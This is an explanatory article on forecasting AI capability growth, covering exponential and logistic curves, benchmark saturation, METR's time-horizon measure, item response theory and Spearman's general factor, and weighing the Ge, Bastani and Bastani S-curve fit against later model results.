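# Early growth in AI capability curves and the question of a single general factor: what forecasters can infer

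## Background: capability curves, test scores and hidden abilities

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often start from a capability curve, which plots some measure of AI performance against time or against an input such as computing power. The simplest forecast is that a curve that has risen for some years will continue as before, but there are two reasons to doubt it. First, the early part of a curve may hold little information about where it will level off, if it does so at all. Second, the performance measure, often a blend of many tests, may not represent any single ability, or its units may mean different things at different points on the scale. Assessing these doubts requires a little of the mathematics of growth and the theory of testing, much of which is older than AI.

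### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. With a starting value y(0) and a growth rate r,

y(t) = y(0) · e^(rt)

The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r, and it is the same everywhere on the curve. If y(0) is 1 and r is 0.693 per year, the quantity doubles every year and reaches 8 after three years and 1,024 after ten. On a logarithmic axis, where equal steps upwards multiply the value by the same amount, exponential growth appears as a straight line.

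Growth can also be superexponential, meaning that the doubling time gets shorter. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The times 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … add up to ten years, so the formula implies an unlimited number of doublings within a decade. No physical quantity can grow that way for the full ten years, so a curve like this can only describe part of that period.

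The logistic curve, the best-known S-curve, goes back to work on population growth in the 1830s. Its formula is

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and m is the date of the inflection point, the moment at which the curve stops steepening. The speed of growth at any moment is r · y · (1 − y/K), which is exponential growth multiplied by the share of the room that remains. While y is tiny compared with K, the last factor is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential. At half the ceiling the curve is at its steepest, and after that the gains shrink. (Half the ceiling is peculiar to the logistic curve. The Gompertz curve, another S-curve, has its inflection point at about 37% of the ceiling.)

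For example, take a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 that starts at 1 and has the same early growth rate as the exponential above.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 24.4 | 39.3 | 72.1 | 91.2 |

The inflection point comes at 6.6 years, when the value is 50. In year three the two curves differ by about 6%, a gap that a modest measurement error would hide. By year ten they differ by a factor of eleven.

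### What a benchmark score can and cannot show

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI models, usually by the share of tasks that a model gets right. Such a score must lie between 0 and 100%, so it cannot grow exponentially for long. Once it passes 50%, it cannot double again. If models start near zero on a benchmark and end near 100%, their score curve must flatten at the top, regardless of how their underlying abilities are changing.

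Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a logistic curve for each benchmark to convert a model's general ability into an expected score. The horizontal axis shows ability, not time as in the table above. In the middle of the curve, a small gain in ability raises the score considerably. Near 0% and 100%, models with a wide range of abilities get almost the same score, so it is hard to tell from the benchmark which of two models is better. A benchmark is saturated when the best models have all reached the flat top of the curve. A benchmark with a steep curve separates models sharply, but only within a narrow band of ability, and it saturates soon after models enter that band.

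Because benchmarks saturate, a record of AI progress over many years needs either a chain of benchmarks or a scale without a lid.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, chose a scale of the latter kind. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system is expected to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mainly from software engineering and machine-learning research, that take people from seconds to many hours. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person 3 seconds, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading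 strategies to run thirty times faster takes 8 hours.

Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the length of the task. AI models then made about eight attempts at each task, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. For each model the researchers fitted the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

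In this formula, p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon by definition.

A model with a 4-hour horizon and β = 1 succeeds on a 1-hour task 80% of the time. Using natural logarithms, log 4 − log 1 is 1.386, e^(−1.386) is 0.25, and p is 1 / 1.25, or 80%. On a 16-hour task, the model succeeds 20% of the time. With a gentler slope of β = 0.5, the two success rates become 67% and 33%. A slope near 1 is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. By METR's formula for the 80% horizon, h · (1/4)^(1/β), a fourfold gap means β = 1 and a sixfold gap means a β of about 0.77.

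A 4-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long the AI works on them. The human time depends on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code. Some task lengths are also estimated rather than timed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the lengths in the later, larger set of 228 tasks are expert estimates, because human attempts were missing or too few had succeeded.

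The advantage of this approach is that h has no upper limit and can in principle keep doubling, as it did about every seven months in the first estimate by Kwa and colleagues. But none of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours, so the estimate of h for a very capable model relies on a few of the longest tasks.

### How a statistical model infers ability and difficulty together

METR takes the difficulty of a task from outside, from the clock. Item response theory, a body of statistical methods that grew up around educational testing, can do without any outside yardstick. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each task a difficulty d, and ties them to the chance of success p:

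p = σ(a(θ − d))

The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the task separates slightly weaker from slightly stronger test-takers. The link function, σ, turns the gap between ability and difficulty into an expected score. When all tasks share one value of a, statisticians call this the Rasch model.

Nobody can observe θ or d. A computer estimates them from a table of results, usually with many gaps, by searching for the abilities and difficulties that make those results most probable. A toy example shows how this can work even when two models have never taken the same test. In this example, a is 1, and σ(2) is 88%.

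- Model A scores 50% on an easy test.
- Model B scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on a hard one.
- Model C has taken only the hard test and scores 88%.

If the easy test is assigned a difficulty of 0, then A has ability 0 and B has ability 2. Since B gets half of the hard test right, that test has difficulty 2, and C has ability 4. The fitted model also predicts the missing scores: 98% for C on the easy test and 12% for A on the hard one. It can do this because B took both tests, which puts A and C on the same scale. Real results never agree this neatly, so the fit is the best available compromise.

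The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Predictions stay the same if one adds 100 to every ability and difficulty, or multiplies them all by ten and divides every discrimination by ten. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, notes that its own scale is arbitrary in the same way. The paper needed a common scale because no single benchmark had scores for every AI model in its sample. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer-science research and development, sets one AI model at zero and counts ten points for each unit of θ. It defines a task's difficulty as the ability at which an agent passes it half the time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes the same kind of joint estimate, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each model.

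All of these scales assume that one number is enough to describe each model's ability. If A were better at mathematics and B better at programming, the validity of the indirect comparison between A and C would depend on what the two tests contained.

### Spearman's school marks and the general factor

Psychologists faced this problem long before there were AI models to test. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, studied the boys at an English preparatory school. He had rankings of the boys in Classics, French, English, mathematics and musical ability. He also tested their hearing by playing pairs of tones and having each boy write down which was higher. He then calculated the correlation between each pair of the six rankings. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that is positive when those who rank high on one measure tend to rank high on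 the other.

All fifteen correlations were positive. The lowest was 0.40, between music and telling tones apart, and the highest was 0.83, between Classics and French. Even mathematics and music, which seem to have little in common, correlated at 0.51. Psychologists now use the term "positive manifold" for this pattern, in which scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively with each other.

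Spearman also noticed that Classics had the strongest correlations with the other measures in the table, followed by French, English and then mathematics, and that this order stayed nearly the same whichever measure they were compared with. A single common factor would produce this pattern. If a boy's standing in each subject combines one factor common to all the subjects with something specific to that subject, then the correlation between two subjects is the product of their loadings, where a subject's loading is the weight of the common factor in it. Loadings of 0.96 for Classics, 0.88 for French and 0.65 for music predict correlations of 0.84 between Classics and French (0.83 in the table), 0.62 between Classics and music (0.63 in the table) and 0.57 between French and music (0.57 in the table).

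A general factor is a single statistical dimension on which scores on many different tests all load positively. Spearman attributed the correlations between tests to a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets matter because loadings cannot show whether there is one underlying ability or several that usually go together. His evidence was thin. Thirty-three boys took the hearing test, the table leaves out those who were not learning music, and he wrote that the claim needed a far broader basis before anyone accepted it as a general principle. Researchers have since found positive correlations in a great many sets of human tests, but they still dispute what causes them.

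The same calculation applies with AI models in place of the boys and benchmarks in place of the school subjects. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, a single number per model will reproduce most of a large table of scores, and an item response model with one θ per AI model will fit reasonably well. If they don't, θ is an average over different abilities, and its value depends on which benchmarks are included.

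### Exponential growth on which scale?

METR's formula has the same form as the item response formula, with log h in place of ability and log t in place of difficulty. Linear growth in log h across a series of models is therefore the same progress as exponential growth in their time horizon. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

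In a hypothetical series of models, the best model's ECI rises by 10 points every year and the exchange rate stays constant. All the models take the same benchmark, on which a model with an ECI of 150 scores 50%.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
| Time horizon | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
| Benchmark score | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

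Progress is a straight line on the first scale, an exponential with a six-month doubling time on the second, and an S-curve that has nearly flattened on the third. A forecaster who saw only the bottom row might mistake the test's ceiling for a limit on AI and report that AI had reached it in year four.

The gain in ability needed for a tenfold increase in time horizon may also vary along the curve. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models, estimating from the data how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes humans, rather than assuming a fixed relationship. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model series therefore moves from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look equally large on a logarithmic axis.

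"AI is growing exponentially" is a claim about a particular scale, and a forecaster who extends the curve also assumes that the scale will keep measuring what it has measured so far. If benchmarks share a general factor, there is a single underlying curve to forecast. Otherwise there are several, and each may bend at a different time.

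## The case that early growth overstates where AI is heading

Critics of AI forecasts made this case decades before anyone plotted a time horizon. Their argument was originally about what early successes mean. A more recent version concerns the shape of METR's curve and has the advantage that new models can test it.

### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the name "first-step fallacy", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used it to criticize the AI research of his day. Dreyfus described the fallacy as the belief that AI researchers have been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI" since their first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell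 (2021) returned to the fallacy in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*.

Mitchell gives later examples. Admirers of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue thought an AI revolution had begun. IBM later promoted its Watson system as the start of a new era in computing, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was called a step toward general intelligence. Mitchell writes that people who see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area often assume the whole field has moved that much closer to general AI. Dreyfus argued that progress along this supposed continuum kept running into the same obstacle, common sense.

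A monkey climbing a tree makes real but limited progress. A chart of its height would rise for a while, and nobody could tell from it where the treetop was until the monkey was close. Going higher than the treetop would take a different method.

The same complaint applies to METR's chart. It places tasks of a minute, an hour and a month on one axis, so a series of models that has moved from minutes to hours looks as if it is heading for months. Using one axis assumes that a month-long project is a longer version of an hour-long task. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives a reason for caution in reporting that time horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude.

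The warning has a mixed record. Deep Blue's chess-playing did not grow into a general system, but GPT-3 now stands near the beginning of METR's series, and later language models complete software tasks that take people hours. So one of Mitchell's examples did turn out to be a step along a scale that people care about, though perhaps not the whole way to general intelligence. A forecaster cannot do much with the warning, because it is only that early success *need not* lead further. It doesn't include a level at which progress will stop or a date, both of which a logistic curve provides.

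### How little an early curve reveals about its ceiling

Long before the inflection point, the 1 in the denominator of the logistic curve, y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), hardly matters. The curve is then almost the same as the exponential

x(t) = K · e^(r(t − m))

Dividing the logistic curve by this exponential gives

y / x = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − m))) = 1 − y/K

The curve's percentage shortfall against the exponential therefore equals the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling, the curve is 5% below the exponential. At the inflection point, it is half the exponential's value, or one doubling behind. The growth rate, r(1 − y/K), falls by the same proportion, so the doubling time at the inflection point is twice what it was at the start.

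The table below applies this to a curve with an early doubling time of seven months, METR's original estimate.

| Share of the ceiling reached | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings behind the exponential | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Current doubling time, in months | 7.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 | 14 | 70 |
| Months since the 5% mark | 0 | 8 | 19 | 30 | 52 |

Such a curve takes two and a half years to go from 5% of its ceiling to half of it, and for most of that time the slowdown is hard to see. According to METR, the error bars on a single model's horizon have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. The curve's whole shortfall from the exponential at the inflection point is the same size, so a single model measured then could appear to be on the exponential by chance. A series of models gives a better chance of detecting the slowdown, because errors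 in comparisons between models are somewhat smaller.

Forecasters who expect a ceiling also have trouble locating it from early data. The early part of the curve depends on the ceiling K and the inflection date m only through the product K · e^(−rm), which stays the same if the ceiling doubles and the inflection point moves one doubling time later. Ceilings of 10 hours and 1,000 hours, with suitable inflection dates, leave almost the same early record. The mathematics supports the sceptic's claim that a good exponential fit to early data is no evidence against a plateau. It also means that a forecaster who names a particular plateau needs data from near the bend or some knowledge of what would cause the plateau.

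Percentage scores seem to avoid the problem, because their ceiling is known. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a Substack essay from March 2026, examines four charts in which Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, drew exponential curves through benchmark scores. One covers GDPval, in which experts compare AI and human work on tasks from across the economy. The fitted curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March, so it would pass 100% around 21 April. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the curve had already reached 100%, and the eight latest models all scored below the curve.

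The essay is right that nobody should fit an exponential to a score capped at 100%. Its further conclusion, that the scores are evidence against exponential improvement in AI, is much weaker, because capped scores flatten near 100% however fast the underlying ability is improving. Showing that AI itself is levelling off requires an uncapped measure, and METR's time horizon was the obvious one to try.

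### The S-curve of Ge, Bastani and Bastani

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to data on the 15 AI models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also considered a logistic curve in their original study, and reported an inflection point far in the future. With the newer data, Ge and colleagues estimated an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the date of their preprint.

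Their curve has the form

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is a model's 50% time horizon, d is its release date and γ is the ceiling. The three fitted parameters take the values that minimise the squared difference between the curve and METR's horizons. On this reading, the rapid gains since September 2024 are the steep, nearly straight middle of an S-curve.

September 2024 is when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and its developers train it specifically to do this well. Ge and colleagues propose that this was a new technology on top of an older one that was running out. Base models had improved exponentially until about 2023 as developers added data and made the models larger, and then flattened as the cost of doing so became prohibitive. Reasoning kept the overall trend going. They write the idea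 as a product:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

The curve b stands for base capability and r for reasoning capability. The term with r applies only to models that have reasoning and use it. For other models, the bracket equals 1, which leaves only the base curve. Ge and colleagues tried logistic curves, exponentials and splines (curves made of joined polynomial pieces) for b and r. With logistic curves, base capability has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning capability on 6 June 2026, four months after the preprint came out.

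They then compared how far each curve missed METR's horizons. The last column shows the square root of each error, which is roughly the size of a typical miss.

| Curve | What the fit used | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | Horizons in minutes | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, logistic | Passes and fails on tasks | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
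| Base and reasoning, spline | Passes and fails on tasks | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, exponential | Passes and fails on tasks | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic curve does best by a wide margin, and the logistic version is also clearly the best of the two-component models. Ge and colleagues still call continued exponential growth plausible and do not take these results as proof of a plateau. They describe their account as "a compelling alternative rather than a definitive rebuttal".

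### Growth from stacked technologies

The two-component model is a small example of a more general argument, that a long exponential may consist of several S-curves, each from a different technology, with a new one taking off as the last one levels off. The record for aircraft speed has this shape. Scott Alexander, who draws the opposite conclusion about AI, describes it in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* as three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each generation improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since the last generation, because nobody had enough reason to pay for another.

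Anyone who extrapolated the speed record while it was rising quickly was betting, perhaps without realising it, that a new engine would arrive. Ge and colleagues argue that extending METR's trend similarly means predicting that breakthroughs as large as reasoning will keep coming. Such breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, but another is not guaranteed.

Ge and colleagues support the argument with a theorem. Take k logistic curves with the same growth rate and a ceiling of 1, space their inflection points at equal intervals α, and multiply them:

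f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

If α is at least 2, the theorem divides the history of f into three periods. Up to x = 0, well before the first inflection point, f grows like e^(kx), which is a true exponential. Between then and the last inflection point, f is approximately

exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

After the last inflection point, f lies between 1/4 and 1, so it can at most quadruple however long one waits.

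The paper says that in the middle period progress "continues exponentially until the final inflection point", though the base of the exponent shrinks along the way. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, and each factor grows at a rate equal to its remaining distance from its ceiling. The overall rate is therefore close to the number of curves that have not yet levelled off. Suppose there are three curves, and performance doubles every four months while all three are rising. The doubling time lengthens to six months once one has flattened and to a year once two have, and growth nearly stops once all three have. On a logarithmic axis, this looks like a line whose slope falls in stages.

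In METR's data, however, growth has sped up. On the original set of tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for those since 2024. The product in the theorem cannot speed up like this, because all of its factors grow at their fastest rate from the start. Nor can a single logistic curve, because its growth rate falls from the start.

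Growth in the fitted model can speed up before it levels off because of the "1 +" in the model's second factor. If γ₂ is 19, reasoning eventually multiplies the time horizon by 20. The factor is only 1.19 when r is at 1% of its ceiling, 10.5 at 50% and 19.8 at 99%. The new technology therefore adds almost nothing at first, then a lot, then almost nothing more. A series of such technologies, each taking off as the previous one fades, produces a staircase on a logarithmic axis. If the data are noisy and the steps overlap, the staircase is hard to distinguish from a straight line. This version of the argument is better than the theorem because it allows for faster growth after 2024, and growth still levels off eventually.

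Other evidence also suggests that reasoning gave such a push. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted data not used to fit them, on four measures of capability. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models.

### How the fits hold up

The table of errors is weaker evidence than it appears, because the curves were fitted to different measures. Only the single logistic curve was fitted directly to minimise squared error in minutes, which gave it an advantage on that measure. METR's exponential minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon, where it explains 98% of the variation. The two-component curves maximise the probability of the observed passes and fails on individual tasks. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that these differences make the comparison unfair.

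The last row of the table shows how unfair the comparison is. A product of two exponentials can match METR's single exponential almost perfectly if γ₂ is set close to zero, so it should not fit eight times worse when both are fitted to the same target.

Measuring errors in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. METR's original estimate for GPT-4 was 5.4 minutes, so a curve that predicts twice that value is off by 5.4 minutes, a squared error of 29. For GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at 173 minutes, a miss of only 10% gives a squared error of 299. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 miss instead counts about fifty times as much as the Codex Max miss.

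A rough reconstruction of the single logistic curve levels off at about 207 minutes. It has its inflection point on 6 June 2025 and passes through METR's original figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 minutes, February 2025) and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The models on either side of the inflection point suggest a similar ceiling. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, which puts the inflection point at about 100 minutes. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at that point, or about 200 minutes here. The fit therefore implied that AI would never get much beyond tasks of three and a half hours.

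Traced backwards, the reconstructed curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four seconds and GPT-2 a horizon of two millionths of a second. The error on GPT-4 adds less than 2 to the mean squared error, so correcting it would barely improve the fit. The curve describes 2025 well but the years before it very badly. One could argue with some justification that GPT-2 is irrelevant to what happens next, but then the evidence for a plateau comes from about half a dozen models released within little more than a year.

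All of these comparisons are also in-sample, meaning they test each curve on the data used to fit it. Extra parameters almost always improve an in-sample fit. The exponential has two parameters, the single logistic curve has three, and the logistic version of the two-component model has six, not counting the slopes for individual AI models. Ge and colleagues name in-sample testing as a key limitation, attribute it to the small amount of data, and ask others to check the rival curves against later models.

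The first such check was already available two weeks before the preprint, when METR was quoting a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model not among the 15. That estimate is 40% above the implied ceiling, but it is weak evidence on its own because its 95% confidence interval, 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, includes the ceiling.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is a far more serious problem. METR puts its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes (719 minutes), about three and a half times the ceiling. That figure is uncertain, because METR estimates in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that reasonable alternative fits lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. A full 35% reduction would still leave almost eight hours, more than twice the ceiling.

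METR had also changed its tasks in the meantime. The new, larger suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR measured several models on both suites, which gives an idea of how much the change could have raised horizon estimates. The estimate rose by 11% for Opus 4.5, 29% for o3 and 55% for GPT-5, the largest increase. Raising the ceiling by 55% brings it to about 320 minutes. Even after a 35% reduction, Opus 4.6's horizon is almost 50% above that raised ceiling.

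The two-component model did no better than METR's exponential in the short run. The two projections stay close until about July 2026, so their forecasts for February were similar. An exponential that starts from GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes and doubles every seven months reaches about 230 minutes by February, but Opus 4.6 reached three times that. Both forecasts were too low, for reasons unrelated to whether they predict a later plateau.

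One piece of evidence from late 2025 favours the sceptics. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, a post carrying METR's announcement, gives the model an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, compared with 32 minutes for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Measured at 80% reliability, there was no gain between the two models, while the 50% horizon rose by two thirds. The stall may come from METR's method, though. METR says its logistic model tends to fit slopes that are too shallow, which lowers 80% horizons. Other reasonable fits raise them by up to 100% for recent models. Two models are also too few to establish a plateau.

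Ge and colleagues later turned the preprint into a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The abstract of *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* repeats the claim that the inflection point has already passed and mentions no newer models. It also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts and better academic discussion of them. This does not adequately answer the evidence from Opus 4.6, because the claim about June 2025 depends on a ceiling that Opus 4.6 has exceeded.

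### What survives of the two-component argument

Opus 4.6's performance rules out one particular ceiling, but a higher one is still possible. A new fit would put the inflection point later. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the newer task suite, found that a curve with a ceiling on ability fits about as well as three that keep rising.

The idea that reasoning was a separate push with its own end also holds up, but the dates attached to it are much less reliable. The last of the 15 models without reasoning is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the estimated inflection point of base capability comes 30 days later. Every later model in the data has reasoning, so from then on METR's figures show only the product of the base and reasoning curves. How much of the later progress is attributed to each curve depends on the shapes that Ge and colleagues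 assumed. If base capability kept growing after 2024, reasoning contributed less than they think, and their base curve levels off too soon.

Another danger is that the model can explain anything. If horizons rise faster than expected, a forecaster can say that reasoning had more room to grow than the fit suggested, or that a third technology has arrived. A model that can fit any result is no use for forecasting, so someone has to measure the components separately. One way would be to test new AI models with reasoning switched off, where the developer allows it, and see whether their horizons are still growing. That would show the base curve directly, at least for models that still work normally without reasoning.

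*Large language models are not improving exponentially* suggests that higher scores come more from heavier spending than from more efficient models. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of 20 types of puzzle, the best-scoring model in March 2026 cost $8.08 per attempt, the runner-up cost $5.07, and a model with a notably lower score cost $1.27. If the suggestion is right, part of the growth in capability curves will slow when growth in spending per task does.

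A similar limit applies to training. Developers train reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% of a developer's computing budget, it gets fifty times as much computing power without any increase in the budget. After that, its share can at most double, and any growth beyond that has to come from a larger budget. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* uses this kind of reasoning. It puts growth in METR's horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of spending on computing power.

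This forecast is more useful than a date from a fitted curve because it is based on a cause that outsiders can try to track. The slowdown it predicts is much milder than a plateau, since growth at the old rate would still triple time horizons every year. According to the same post, the current pace suggests artificial general intelligence within about three years.

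## The case for extending the trend

People who extend METR's trend accept that it will bend some day, but argue that this does not tell anyone when, and that forecasters who guess "about now" have a poor record. Scott Alexander makes this case in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay from May 2026. He agrees that every exponential eventually turns into an S-curve, but does not accept this as a reply to a forecast. He thinks someone who says AI will never reach a given level should explain what will stop it, with numbers for things like data centres and algorithms. Otherwise, in his view, they are treating AI as a black box and should forecast it as they would any other trend they cannot explain.

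### METR's trend and its doubling times

The trend itself is a simple fit. Kwa and colleagues took the frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025 and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon h against the release date d:

log h = a + b · d

The slope b gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. A straight line through the horizons themselves fitted poorly, and so did a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

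Kwa and colleagues did not forecast with a logistic curve because early data cannot show where a ceiling lies. Without evidence of levelling off, they wrote in an appendix, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". METR still gives this reason on its website. It favours neither continued growth nor a plateau, because the same data cannot rule out a ceiling just above the latest model.

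A better argument for extending the line is that its slope is easier to measure than its height and matters more to the forecast. Kwa and colleagues give an example starting from OpenAI's o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes. A month of human work, or 167 hours, is about eight doublings away, which would take 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If o1's true horizon were only half as long, reaching a month would take 0.6 years longer, whereas a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

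Many errors shift the trend line up or down without changing its slope. For example, if METR happened to pick tasks that are unusually hard for AI, every model's horizon would be too low. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human task times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and the true trend steeper than the measured one.

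The doubling time depends on the period. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on its larger task suite in January. Dror Poleg's dashboard gives the fitted values from METR's results file for models up to April 2026. The last column of the table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon in February 2026, which is 3.8 doublings short of a month of work.

| Estimate | Models released since | Doubling time | Horizon reaches one month |
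|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 | 207 days | April 2028 |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 |
| METR, January 2026 | 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 |
| METR, January 2026 | 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 |
| Poleg | 2019 | 188 days | January 2028 |
| Poleg | 2023 | 129 days | June 2027 |

Other estimates from 2026 are close to four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives roughly four.

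Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the change in task suite. The doubling time since 2023 is 131 days on the new suite, compared with 165 on the old one. Switching suites raised the estimated horizons of recent models and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%, which made the trend line steeper. METR says the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition". The 89-day figure also covers only two years of models.

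Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, which could also create false acceleration. The growth over the year from February 2025 was all above that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour at the start of that year and Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours by the end, a doubling about every hundred days. Over these longer tasks, Nguyen and Fithian's conversion from human time to AI difficulty is close to linear in the logarithm of human time.

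### Longer and messier tasks

By May 2026, METR's test could no longer reliably measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times based on human attempts, and the other 26 had estimated times. A forecast that extended the trend to month-long tasks therefore went well beyond what METR could check.

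METR published a new set of results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays some of the findings from a report in MIT Technology Review. The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

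Reinforcement learning may explain the difference. It needs a reward, and a computer can give one automatically for a working program or a correct proof. Rewarding the choice of a good research direction is much harder, because it may take months to learn whether the direction was good. So the trend may continue for work that a computer can check while other work improves more slowly.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues checked whether progress was slower on messier tasks. They rated their tasks on 16 features of messy real work, such as limited resources, changing surroundings and mistakes that cannot be undone. Each extra feature lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. But on tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and the cleaner tasks. That is encouraging for anyone extending the trend,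 but none of the tasks had more than 8 of the 16 features, and Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15.

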